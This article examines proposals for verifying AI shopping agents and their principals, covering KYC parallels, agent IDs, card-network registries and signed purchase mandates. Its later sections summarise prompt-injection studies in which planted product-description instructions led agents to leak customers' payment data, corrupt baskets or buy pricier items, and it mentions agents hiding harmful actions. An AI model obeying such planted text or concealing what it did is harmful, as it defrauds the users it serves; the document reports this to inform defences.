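# Know Your Agent: the case for verifying AI agents and the people behind them

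## Customer checks and the first proposals for identifying agents

Know Your Agent (KYA) is the principle that an AI agent should prove who it is, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do before it transacts. An AI agent here means software that takes actions, such as purchases, to reach a goal it is given. The name echoes know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which legally require banks and similar firms to establish who their customers are. Payment firms, start-ups and investors adopted the slogan in 2025.

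Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for no more than $400. The agent compares fares, opens an airline's website, enters her name and card number, and buys a ticket for $520. The sale looks ordinary to the airline. It cannot tell which company runs the agent, so it would not know whom to call if the software misbehaved. It cannot tell whether the agent acts for the woman named on the card or for a thief who has copied the number. It also cannot see the $400 limit, which exists only in her instructions. If she disputes the charge, the airline has little evidence that she agreed to it.

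The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. The company that runs the software is its operator, and a business that runs its own agent is both. The airline lacks a credential, a digitally signed statement about the agent or its principal that others can verify. A digital signature is a code that the signer makes with a secret key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the traveller had signed a statement that this agent may spend up to $400 on a flight, the airline could confirm that her key made the signature and that nobody had altered the text since. The signature alone would not show that the key is hers. Somebody has to establish that link beforehand, and banks do this through KYC.

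### What a bank has to know

American law introduced the duty in stages. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and file reports that help investigators follow money. Section 326 of the Patriot Act of 2001 then required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. As of July 2026, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires each bank to have a written programme. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. Within a reasonable time after opening the account, it must verify the customer's identity with a passport, a driver's licence or other means. It must also compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists and keep the identifying data for five years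 after the account closes. The programme must specify when the bank will refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer whose identity it cannot verify, and when it will report that customer as suspicious.

These checks must enable the bank to form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true ...", which falls well short of certainty. A bank that followed a sound procedure but was fooled by an excellent forgery has not necessarily broken the rule. Supervisors also look at the procedure. Under the examiners' manual of the FDIC (2024), the federal agency that insures bank deposits, minor weaknesses and technical violations do not by themselves make a programme inadequate. Knowing who a customer is tells a bank little about what the customer will do next. Guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and other agencies calls the identification programme "only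 one part" of a bank's defences against money laundering.

The regulation requires each bank to have a procedure for customers who cannot pass the ordinary check because they have no valid photo identification. The bank may compare their details with a credit bureau's file, ask another bank for a reference or contact them directly. A person with no street address can give a relative's address. Defenders of KYC can fairly point to this flexibility, but it probably helps less than it seems to, because a person with no passport and no bank account may well have no credit file or bank reference either.

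Banks have also had to repeat some checks. A separate due diligence rule requires them to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and originally required them to do so again whenever the company opened another account. In November 2026 the Treasury proposed writing an existing exemption from these repeat checks into the rule. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, relays the official count of 14,554 covered institutions and about 5.46 million company account openings a year. These figures don't show what each check costs or how many launderers it stops. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would cut "unnecessary burden", according to the summary in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The Treasury still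 defends the core of the system as integral to fighting money laundering, and the proposal confirms that banks may ask for more information about owners when the risk calls for it.

A computer checks a signature in milliseconds, so a shop could examine an agent's credential at every purchase without the labour that repeated checks demand of banks. The work comes at enrolment, when somebody must tie a key to a real person or firm, and any mistake made then carries into every later check.

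A bank may also rely on another institution's identification of a shared customer if that institution is federally regulated and certifies each year, by contract, that it has carried out its anti-money-laundering programme. A shop that trusts a registry, a list of approved agents and their public keys, similarly relies on someone else's check, but no comparable duty backed the registries that the card networks announced in 2025.

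### Where the comparison strains

That difference matters because KYC is a legal duty and KYA began as a voluntary scheme. An earlier voluntary scheme on the web was run by TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrustARC often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make. It also cites a 2009 finding by Edelman that sites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The likely reason is adverse selection, because less trustworthy sites have the most to gain from a certificate. Identity is easier to check than a privacy policy, so this precedent doesn't show that KYA will fail, but it does suggest that a credential is of little use to a shop that doesn't know how the issuer works.

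In the law article *How to Count AIs* (March 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt that market demand can close the gap. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and so had no chance to ask for identification. A deceptive agent can present false identification. A money launderer dealing with an agent would prefer not to see any, and many honest businesses would prefer not to check, because checking costs money and a firm that never checked can plead ignorance. They conclude that the law should eventually require agents to carry identification in economically significant dealings and require businesses to verify it, perhaps beginning with finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

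A mandate would still have to be tied to a particular agent, which is a deeper problem for the comparison with bank customers. A person is one lasting individual with one body, whereas it can be unclear where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that lets an agent called Claude improve its internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and works with a cluster of small open-source agents, which in turn consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist. The logs show that a particular build of Claude approved the routing, but nobody claims it. The number of agents involved depends on whether one counts models, running copies, conversations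 or groups that share a goal. An agent can also change gradually as its operator updates the model and its memory fills, until it is hard to say whether the agent that earned a good reputation is the one now using it.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action to a responsible human, and they liken it to KYC. Thick identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because even an owner who takes all reasonable care won't foresee or watch every decision an agent makes, and punishing that owner deters nothing.

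Their answer to both is the "A-corp", a registered legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. When it is created, one agent receives a master key, which it can use to issue narrower permissions to other agents. One copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another might be allowed to spend up to $100. A shop would check the permission's signature against a public registry, and an investigator could later trace any action through the permission and the master key to the human owners. Whatever an agent does under the entity's key counts as the entity's act, even if the agent exceeded its instructions, so nobody has to settle how many agents there were.

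How well this solves the thin problem depends on how securely the keys are kept. If an attacker steals a key or tricks its holder, the entity pays, which is harsh on the owner but makes it clear to the shop who is liable. Owners would risk only what they had put into the entity, unless a court set that protection aside, as courts can when owners leave a company without adequate funds or use it to hide fraud. The proposal is less settled on privacy. Arbel and colleagues want transparent ownership, with transfers recorded publicly, but they also compare the credential to a bank card that hides the holder's name from the merchant. The registry could meet both aims only by keeping part of its record closed.

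Requiring companies to disclose their owners also goes against recent US policy. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reported in August that FinCEN had permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their true owners to it, which ended a database that banks had hoped to use. Banks must still ask company customers who owns them, but an A-corp law would require agent-run entities to make a disclosure that the federal government has just stopped requiring of ordinary businesses.

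The solution to the thick problem is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. The agent with the master key therefore has reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and A-corps that choose badly will lose their assets and disappear. The surviving A-corps should behave like single agents that respond to fines. This depends on managers that plan far enough ahead for a future loss to affect their decisions. A judgment three months later can't deter an agent that exists for twenty minutes to tune a router, so deterrence depends entirely on the longer-lived agent above it. Another worry is that the scheme gives property to software that may behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Arbel and colleagues reply that such software would seek resources anyway,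 and that a court can seize assets it can see.

### Proposals before the slogan

Researchers were working on lighter tools before payment firms adopted the phrase. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifying each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, much as a tail number identifies one aircraft among many of the same model. The ID would hold a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which they tentatively suggested could include a document describing the system, a database of past incidents, and links to any instance that created this one or was created by it. The links matter most when an agent splits up its work. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates helpers to make scam calls, and police follow the links from a helper back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators might find the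 original through internet addresses anyway, in which case the ID would only save time.

A shop can trust such an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its stated author and belongs to the agent that presents it. Signatures and related tools can deal with these requirements. The shop must also trust the author, and the author must have the facts right, which no signature can ensure. Chan and colleagues set both matters aside and left other questions open. People who run agents on their own computers have no operator to issue an ID, and could be locked out like the bank customer without a passport. A holder could lend an ID to somebody else or buy goods for them. Records of an agent's activity could expose its user. The researchers therefore recommended limited trials in areas such as financial transactions, where a service might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them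 in.

In January 2025 Chan, Wei and colleagues placed the ID within a larger set of tools. "Identity binding" would authenticate a person or company and link it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, or the shop could learn only that some real person answers for the agent, as with a personhood credential. "Certification" would add claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human review. The ID would carry both. Their open questions are mostly institutional: who may ask the intermediary for a name, who checks the certifiers, and when a certificate should lapse for an agent that keeps running. They also note that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, so early adopters gain little.

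Neither proposal gives the airline evidence of the $400 limit, which is what it most needs in a dispute. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) focus on permission in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, also from January 2025. They argue that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, which lets people grant an app access to a calendar, for example, and OpenID Connect, which lets them sign in to one website with an account from another. The traveller would log in with an identity provider, such as Google, and register her agent there. She would then sign a "delegation token", a credential that refers to her identity record and the agent's, and can include limits and an expiry date. The airline would check the token and both identity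 records before selling the ticket.

The limits have to be in a form that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to use alone and too vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions where an agent will read and follow them. They suggest that an AI model translate the user's instructions into strict rules, which the user then reviews. A hijacked agent could not exceed a $400 cap enforced this way, though it could still buy the wrong flight for $390. The user may also miss subtle errors in the translation, since people who face constant requests for approval tend to grant them unread. Their proposal would also let the identity provider see which services each agent visits.

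They also expected the token to help in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an agent's act if an outsider reasonably believed that the principal had authorised it, but how the doctrine applies to software is uncertain. A signed permission would give the airline firmer evidence of authority than appearances. The same record would also help the traveller by showing that $520 was more than she had allowed.

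Authority is harder to trace when her agent hires another agent, which hires a third. South and colleagues proposed that each agent restate the limits it receives and keep a record for approval, but did not supply a finished standard for such chains. More than a year later, according to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard let every service along the chain trace the authority back to the person who first gave it.

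## 2025: the case for registering agents before they pay

On 29 April 2025 Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay, a programme that requires an AI agent to register with the card network and pass a check before it can pay on a cardholder's behalf. Mastercard promised that cardholders would have control over what their agents may buy, and that shops and banks would be able to tell when an agent had made a purchase. Mastercard did not explain in the announcement what an operator must show to pass the check.

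A registered agent pays with an "agentic token", a version of the payment tokens that phones already use in place of card numbers for contactless payments. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) describes agentic tokens, which Visa also offers. The network issues each token with a single-use code and restricts both to one buyer, one seller and one amount.

The traveller's agent would therefore not need her real card number, and a thief who copied the token could not spend it at another shop. The fixed amount protects her less than it seems to, because somebody has to choose it. If it is set at $520 for the wrong ticket instead of $400 for the right one, the payment still goes through. In 2026, Verifiable Intent and similar schemes took up the separate problem of whether she had agreed to the price.

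### One check for many agents

In June 2025 the start-up Skyfire launched KYAPay, a protocol that gives agents an identity and a way to pay. Skyfire was already using the phrase "Know-Your-Agent", six months before the investment firm a16z crypto did, though that doesn't establish who coined it.

A KYAPay credential is a short signed text in a format that most web software can already read. It identifies the principal, the operator (which the specification calls the "agent platform") and the agent. By default the principal appears only as an arbitrary identifier that differs from shop to shop, so two airlines could not use it to tell that they had the same customer. The issuer adds a name or email address only if the shop needs it for the purchase and the principal has agreed. Each credential names the shop it is for and expires quickly, after five minutes in Agarwal and Jones's examples.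 A version for payments adds an amount, a currency and the means of settlement, such as an agentic token from a card network.

The credential can also carry a field called "verified", whose only permitted value is "true". The specification provides this field for the principal and the operator, and listing the methods used to verify them is optional. The part about the agent has no such field, only an identifier, a name and, optionally, some internet addresses. An airline could learn that somebody had checked the traveller and the company running her agent, but not whether the agent follows instructions.

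Skyfire's service works similarly. According to Skyfire's *Know Your Agent (KYA)*, a customer buys a subscription and completes one identity check, and all of the customer's agents inherit the result. The check is optional, but a shop can require it. An agent set up five minutes ago with careless instructions has the same status as one that has shopped without trouble for a year. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find somebody to hold responsible, which Arbel and colleagues called thin identity. It doesn't justify calling the agent itself trustworthy, yet at the launch DataDome, a company that filters bots for websites, was labelling Skyfire's traffic "Trusted/Paying Agent".

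The protocol's designers, Agarwal, Jones and Thumma (2026), warn in *Using KYAPay Tokens* that a credential shows only that the principal had authorised the agent when the issuer signed it. If a prompt injection hijacks the agent a minute later, the credential remains valid. A basic credential also works for whoever holds it, so a thief could use it at the same shop until it expires. An issuer can prevent this by tying the credential to a key that the agent must use to sign each request, but this is optional in the July 2026 text because signing every request adds overhead.

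KYAPay was still an internet draft in November 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the web's technical standards, and submission doesn't imply endorsement. Two individuals, one of them at Skyfire, wrote the fourth revision, dated 16 November, and no working group had adopted it. The revision added a requirement that issuers record what evidence they examined, what disclosures the principal authorised and which credentials they issued. A court could use those records to trace a disputed purchase to a person. Unlike the identification rule for banks, the draft sets no retention period. It defers to the law that applies to the issuer, which may set no minimum for a company that isn't a bank.

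### A signed request, step by step

On 14 October 2025, Visa and Mastercard both published plans to help shops handle purchases by AI agents. Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, saying that filters designed to stop bots can also block legitimate purchases by agents. An approved agent would tell the shop whether it was looking up product details or making a purchase, and whether its user was an existing customer. It could also supply payment data. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) set out Mastercard's "acceptance framework". The company that delivers a shop's web pages would check the agent's signature, and the agent would then type a one-time code into the ordinary card form, so the shop would not have to write any new code.

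Both schemes build on Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard by which automated visitors sign their requests. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other companies, had put it forward in May. Websites had previously recognised bots by their internet addresses and by the names they gave themselves, and an impostor can fake both. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list seven checks that Cloudflare makes when an agent asks for a page on a shop's site:

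1. Cloudflare looks for two headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. One describes what the agent signed, and the other contains the signature.
2. It reads the identifier of the agent's key and finds the matching public key. If it has no stored copy, it fetches one from the directory in which Visa or Mastercard lists its registered agents.
3. It confirms that the current time falls between the signature's start and expiry times, which are an hour apart in the sample request.
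4. It checks that nobody has recently used the same "nonce", a string that the agent generates for one request. Without this check, an eavesdropper could copy the request and send it again within the hour.
5. It reads a tag that states the agent's purpose. The tag is "agent-browser-auth" for browsing and "agent-payer-auth" for paying.
6. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, using the request as it arrived. In the sample this text includes the site's name, the page's address, the time limits, the nonce and the tag.
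7. It tests the signature against the rebuilt text with the public key. The test fails if anybody has changed one of those details since the agent signed.

Lohe and Allen's sample request uses the general tag "web-bot-auth", which would fail their own tag check. The sample is probably left over from the original proposal, since the payments company Eco's guide to Visa's protocol lists the two specific tag names.

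If a request passes, somebody with a registered agent's secret key must have signed it for this page within the past hour. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says shops can also verify the user's permission, but the signature is weak evidence of that because software on the agent's side writes the tag. An agent that has misunderstood its user or fallen for a prompt injection can still declare that it is there to pay and sign the declaration correctly. The signed text in the sample also doesn't include a price.

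The networks cover some of this elsewhere. Visa's protocol has further signatures for recognising the customer and for payment. Mastercard's framework allows for "purchase intent data", including the basket's contents and a spending limit, which a shop could keep in case of a dispute. That is close to what the airline needs, but Fourez offers it to shops that connect their systems more deeply with agents. A shop that chooses the version without new code gets the signature and the payment.

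### The argument and the people making it

The slogan reached a wider audience of investors in December 2025, when a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a list of ideas for 2026. Sean Neville, a guest contributor, wrote the entry on "know your agent". His argument, with one step supplied by the card networks, is that shops block bots partly because they cannot tell a customer's agent from a malicious program. A signed credential linking the agent to its principal, its limits and whoever is liable for it would let them tell the difference. Agents therefore need such credentials before they can trade widely. Until they have them, Neville wrote, "merchants will keep blocking agents at the firewall".

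The claim that shops struggle to tell bots apart is well founded, because impostors can easily fake the older signals. It is much less clear how many sales shops lose as a result. Visa cited a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites over a year, but that figure gives little idea of volume without a starting level, and it does not measure blocked purchases.

Shops also have reasons to block agents they can identify. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, notes that some sites don't want bots to see commercially sensitive information such as prices. An airline that doesn't want to be compared with its rivals will still block a comparison agent that has a valid signature. How much trade credentials add therefore depends on how often shops block agents only because they can't identify them.

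Neville's most striking figure is that "non-human identities" in financial services outnumber human employees by 96 to 1. He calls them "unbanked ghosts", which suggests they are would-be customers waiting for accounts. In April 2026 a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents* put the ratio at roughly 100 to 1 and gave automated trading systems, risk engines and fraud models as examples. A fraud model that scores card payments inside a bank doesn't buy anything, and the bank already knows whose it is. The figure shows that financial firms run a lot of software, but it doesn't measure how many agents need to prove their identity to a shop.

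Nearly everyone making this case in 2025 had a commercial interest in it. Visa and Mastercard earn money when people pay by card, and registration would keep agents' purchases on their networks. Cloudflare sells filters that stop bots and planned to sell shops a way to let approved ones through. Skyfire charges for identity checks, and its backers include a16z CSX, Andreessen Horowitz's programme for start-ups. Neville co-founded Circle, helped to create the digital dollar USDC and runs Catena Labs, which builds financial services for agents. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the companies understand bot filters and card fraud, but they are a reason to want evidence from shops before accepting that a lack of credentials is what holds agents back.

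### A programme closer to what banks do

On 12 December 2025 the trade newspaper American Banker published a more demanding proposal for banks, written by Zor Gorelov of the financial consultancy Klaros Group. *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* proposes that a bank should identify an agent and its owner, assess the risks of the agent's behaviour and data handling, then monitor it for as long as it has access. The card networks' signatures deal with the identification, but due diligence and monitoring would be additional work.

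Gorelov's examples show why he wants more than a signature. A customer asks her assistant to move anything above $2,000 from her current account into savings every day, and to keep looking for credit cards with lower interest and transfer her balance to them. The daily transfers may confuse systems that detect fraud by looking for departures from normal human habits, and the repeated card applications may damage her credit score. An identity check would catch neither problem, because the agent is who it claims to be and she has authorised everything it does. He adds that, under American consumer rules, a bank may not be liable for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes, so she could have to bear them herself.

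The programme would be hard to carry out in full. Gorelov wants an agent's logic and decision-making to be transparent and its actions to meet ethical and fiduciary standards, but he names no test for either. Monitoring is more practical for a bank, which sees every movement in a customer's account, than for an airline that sells that customer one ticket a year. A shop would have to rely on someone who sees how the agent behaves in many places. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that shops could report bad behaviour to the company that issued the agent's credential, which could then stop vouching for the agent. They don't say how the issuer would recognise a false report, which a competitor would have a motive to file.

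### Who keeps the list

Whoever can stop vouching for an agent can also refuse to vouch for it at all. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard each kept a directory of the agents it had approved. Lohe and Allen planned a setting that would let a shop admit every agent on those lists past its other defences while still blocking most automated traffic. The networks would then decide whether a small developer's unlisted agent could reach the shop, and the shop's owner might never learn that the agent existed.

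Engineers raised this danger three weeks after the launches, when the IETF's working group on Web Bot Auth met in Montreal. The IETF (2025) minutes record Daniel Gillmor's worry that bots and websites would continue their cat-and-mouse game regardless, and that the standard would mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced companies. His example was a bot from Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, that wants to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Alissa Cooper asked whether identity was only a poor stand-in for behaviour, which is what sites care about. One of the chairs conceded that many in the room disagreed with the group's charter. The standard that both card networks' schemes rely on was therefore still in dispute when they announced them.

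The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a broader criticism in a 2026 essay, which Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*. The group argues that sites could use a preapproved list to shut out competitors, dissidents or anybody who has not paid. It is mainly concerned about crawlers, programs that collect web pages for search engines, archives and AI training. A shopping agent differs because it brings the site a customer. But the foundation lists comparison tools among the uses at risk, and finding a cheaper ticket elsewhere is a large part of what the traveller wants from her agent.

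The objection is somewhat weaker because the existing system is also unfair. Sites already block bots by internet address, and Nottingham points out that the owner of a wrongly blocked bot gets no explanation and can do little about it. If a developer runs a bot on computers rented from a cloud company, the bot loses its reputation when its address changes. A signing key kept by the developer would preserve that reputation, which would help small operators most. This is a good argument for signatures, but it leaves open who should decide which signatures count.

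The card networks answer that they are building on open standards. Visa promised to work with the IETF and with EMVCo, a standards body that the card networks own, and Mastercard invited comments on its framework. Cloudflare went further and proposed a common format for registries, which it says would let anybody publish a list of agents' keys and any website import it. These measures should prevent one company from controlling how agents sign, and they would let a consumer group publish a rival list. But whoever keeps a list would still decide which agents to admit, and the networks' announcements set out no fees, grounds for refusal or right of appeal. A shop also has little reason to import a list from a group it has never heard of when two lists from familiar card companies cover most of its customers.

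Openness also means that somebody has to check who really holds each key. At the Montreal meeting, Jonathan Hoyland observed that anybody can publish another party's public key at their own web address and so pass off that party's requests as their own. KYAPay allows for many issuers, which Agarwal and colleagues compare with the certificate authorities that vouch for the identity of secure websites. The certificate system has audits, a maintained list of accepted authorities and a way to remove those that fail. Agarwal and colleagues call building an equivalent for agents an open problem, and until somebody solves it, each shop has to choose which issuers to trust.

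In an April 2026 article, a16z crypto proposed blockchains as the alternative, calling them a "neutral coordination layer". A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so no single company can alter or close it. This record would hold an agent's identity and permissions, and the agent could use them across shops and payment systems without permission from Visa or Mastercard. This answers part of the objection, because no company could delete an agent from the record. The firm, which invests in blockchain companies, conceded that no common identity standard had yet emerged.

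A blockchain preserves a signed statement but, like a card network's directory, does not guarantee that it is true. If an unknown company records that the traveller's agent belongs to a real, solvent adult, the airline still has to decide whether to trust that company, and it may well trust only Visa and Mastercard. The proposal fits better where the seller hardly cares who is buying, as when one program pays another a fraction of a cent for data, than where an airline may have to refund a disputed $520 fare.

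## Early 2026: proving what the person allowed

An airline that finds the traveller's agent on Visa's or Mastercard's list still doesn't know whether she approved a $520 fare. Registration ties the agent to a company, but only she can confirm what she allowed. On 5 March 2026 Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a draft format it had developed with Google for recording that permission. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promised a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder, her instructions and the purchase. Verifiable Intent is built around the mandate, a signed record of what a principal has allowed an agent to do.

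### Three signatures for a tennis racket

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives this example of a purchase that an agent completes alone: "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse." Three parties sign in turn, and the bank and the buyer each name the key that must sign next.

The buyer's bank, or another company that provides payment credentials, signs a credential long before she wants to buy a racket. The credential contains her email address, the last four digits of her card and the public key of her phone or other device, and it lasts about a year. Mastercard leaves enrolment out of the specification, so the rest of the chain depends on the bank's own check that the device is hers.

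When she asks for the racket, her device signs limits that let the agent spend up to $300 at Tennis Warehouse. She confirms her intent with a biometric step, such as a fingerprint, according to a summary on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so another agent could not use a copy. The limits last between 24 hours and 30 days, which gives the agent time to wait for a sale.

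The agent then fills a basket and uses its own key to sign two records, each valid for about five minutes. The card network receives the payment record, which gives the final amount and the card to charge. The shop receives the checkout record, which lists the contents of the basket. Both records contain the same hash, a short code computed from the final checkout. Any change to the basket would change the hash, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.

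Splitting the records also protects the buyer's privacy, because the card network can approve the payment without learning which racket she chose. But the agent writes both halves, so it must see the full record, even though FIDO says in its summary that no single participant does. The agent's operator could still build a detailed history of her shopping.

Mastercard offers a simpler mode for a buyer who is present, as in "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". Her device signs the exact basket and the final price, and the signature is valid for about 15 minutes. The signature doesn't name a key for the agent, so the agent can only pass the order on. This gives the shop much better evidence of what she wanted, but she has to look at every basket, and people use agents largely to avoid that.

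### Which wrong purchases would pass

The chain enforces limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent pays. It treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as "informational context". If the buyer signs only the price limit and the shop's name, the results would be roughly as follows.

| What the agent orders | Result |
|---|---|
| A $320 racket from Tennis Warehouse | Stopped by the price limit |
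| A $250 racket from another shop | Stopped by the merchant limit |
| A $180 racket with the wrong grip size | Passes |
| A $295 racket when a $150 one would suit her | Passes |
| $290 worth of balls and no racket | Passes |
| Two separate orders of $280 | Depends on whether anybody tracks the total |

A list of permitted products would catch some of these mistakes. Verifiable Intent allows for one, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it is designed to work with, shows how to check a purchase against such a list. Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the user signs a list of acceptable product numbers with an exact quantity for each entry. One example calls for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. Red shoes with the socks would pass, but both pairs of shoes would fail, as would shoes without the socks.

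This would stop the order for $290 worth of balls, but the agent first has to turn "a racket and some balls" into a list of product numbers and quantities. The user approves the list, and she may sign for the wrong grip size without noticing. The shop checks the order against the list, while payment companies check the amount and the payee. A dishonest shop could ignore the list, although the signed copy would remain as evidence.

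Catching the second of the two $280 orders requires a record of the first. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a budget for repeated purchases, and to enforce it, somebody has to add up what the agent has already spent. AP2 also forbids the AI-driven part of the agent from signing a second, overlapping purchase under the same permission unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may reject the second order but don't have to.

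### How the schemes fit together

Google published AP2 in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made in the user's absence, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). In AP2, a mandate is "open" while it only sets limits on a future purchase and "closed" once it authorises a particular basket. These two states roughly match Mastercard's two modes. If a shop's software can't evaluate one of the limits, it can ask the user to approve the basket directly.

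The shop also has to trust the screen on which the user gave her approval. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, an outside issuer, such as her bank, can vouch for the screen, or the shop can trust the agent's operator to show her the terms honestly and sign for her. Relying on the operator is simpler to arrange, but each shop must then decide which operators to trust, the same problem that agent registries raised in 2025.

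On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent to its standards work. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop them further, which gives the two largest card networks strong influence over the result. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on identity systems without a central authority, hosts a separate project called KYA-OS. Adoption of AP2 was still at an early stage that summer, and Aviv and colleagues had to build their own deployment to test because they found no complete public one.

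### When the agent is deceived

A valid chain of signatures shows that the buyer set limits and that her agent stayed within them, but not that the agent behaved well. The main worry is prompt injection. A shop's product descriptions are an obvious place to plant instructions, since a shopping agent has to read them. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing these attacks is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so the protocol is designed only to limit the damage.

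*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes an early test from January. The researchers built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent never put an irrelevant product first in ten trials with honest product descriptions, but it put the attacker's product first in all ten trials with a planted instruction. In another ten trials, the researchers played a malicious user, and the agent revealed somebody else's data twice. The test was small and used a single model that is now old.

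Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) went much further in September, in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They tested the unmodified sample agent that comes with AP2 for purchases in which the user is present, with a merchant that controlled its own product descriptions. On the small Gemini model that the sample uses by default, planted instructions made the agent look up another customer's payment details in 90% of 50 trials and corrupted the basket in 56% of 50. These rates come from the last of three rounds of refining the wording. The rates in the first round were 32% and 14%, so the higher figures apply to a persistent attacker.

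They also tried a subtler attack that contains no instruction. The merchant adds a false statement, which leads the agent to choose a more expensive product. The basket then matches the shop's listing exactly, and every signature is valid. This worked in 73.3% of 90 trials on the default model's successor. Across seventeen Google models the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the larger models did no better. The attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time, but on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 1.2% of the time, often because Claude treated the claim as something to check with the merchant. The weakness is therefore not inherent in shopping agents, but a shop or bank can't tell from a signature which kind of model chose the product.

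Other tests give lower rates because they measure something different. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The tasks included coding and email as well as shopping and finance. Participants generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its reply. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% of those against the least resistant. These rates count every attempt, including many poor ones, whereas Louck and colleagues measured attacks they had already refined. A low rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily try again.

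*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which the strongest models largely resisted manipulation, while weaker ones often sent all their payments to the manipulator. Agents can also choose badly without any attacker. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% on *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a shopping benchmark built from 145 realistic requests. That result is a year old, and newer models may well do better. Still, a mandate would have allowed most of the model's mistakes if the price and the shop were right.

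### Limits, confirmation and reliability records

Supporters of mandates can reply that a deceived agent does little harm if its permission is narrow. The sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked had no limits filled in, so their headline rates are weak evidence of how well limits work. They tested limits separately by applying AP2's payee and amount checks to corrupted purchases from 27 models. The list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments redirected to somebody else. A ceiling set at the advertised price stopped all 534 overcharges. Neither check stopped any of the 597 cases in which the merchant slipped in an extra item without changing the total.

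AP2's product list should catch an extra item that appears on its own line if the shop runs the check honestly, but the researchers didn't test this. Verifiable Intent is more than the after-the-event record they describe, because Mastercard's specification has the amount and payee checked at the time of payment. Judging by these results, those two checks would stop theft and overcharging quite well. They would do much less to prevent a bad choice of product, because a spending limit low enough to prevent one may also rule out the product the user wants.

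Another defence is to ask the user to confirm again, which Fourez expects merchants to do when a purchase seems to need it. Louck and colleagues propose asking whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the user's request. This rule flagged all 68 baskets in which a false claim had steered the agent, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 honest purchases of a more expensive product. The other eight needed no prompt because the user had stated a budget.

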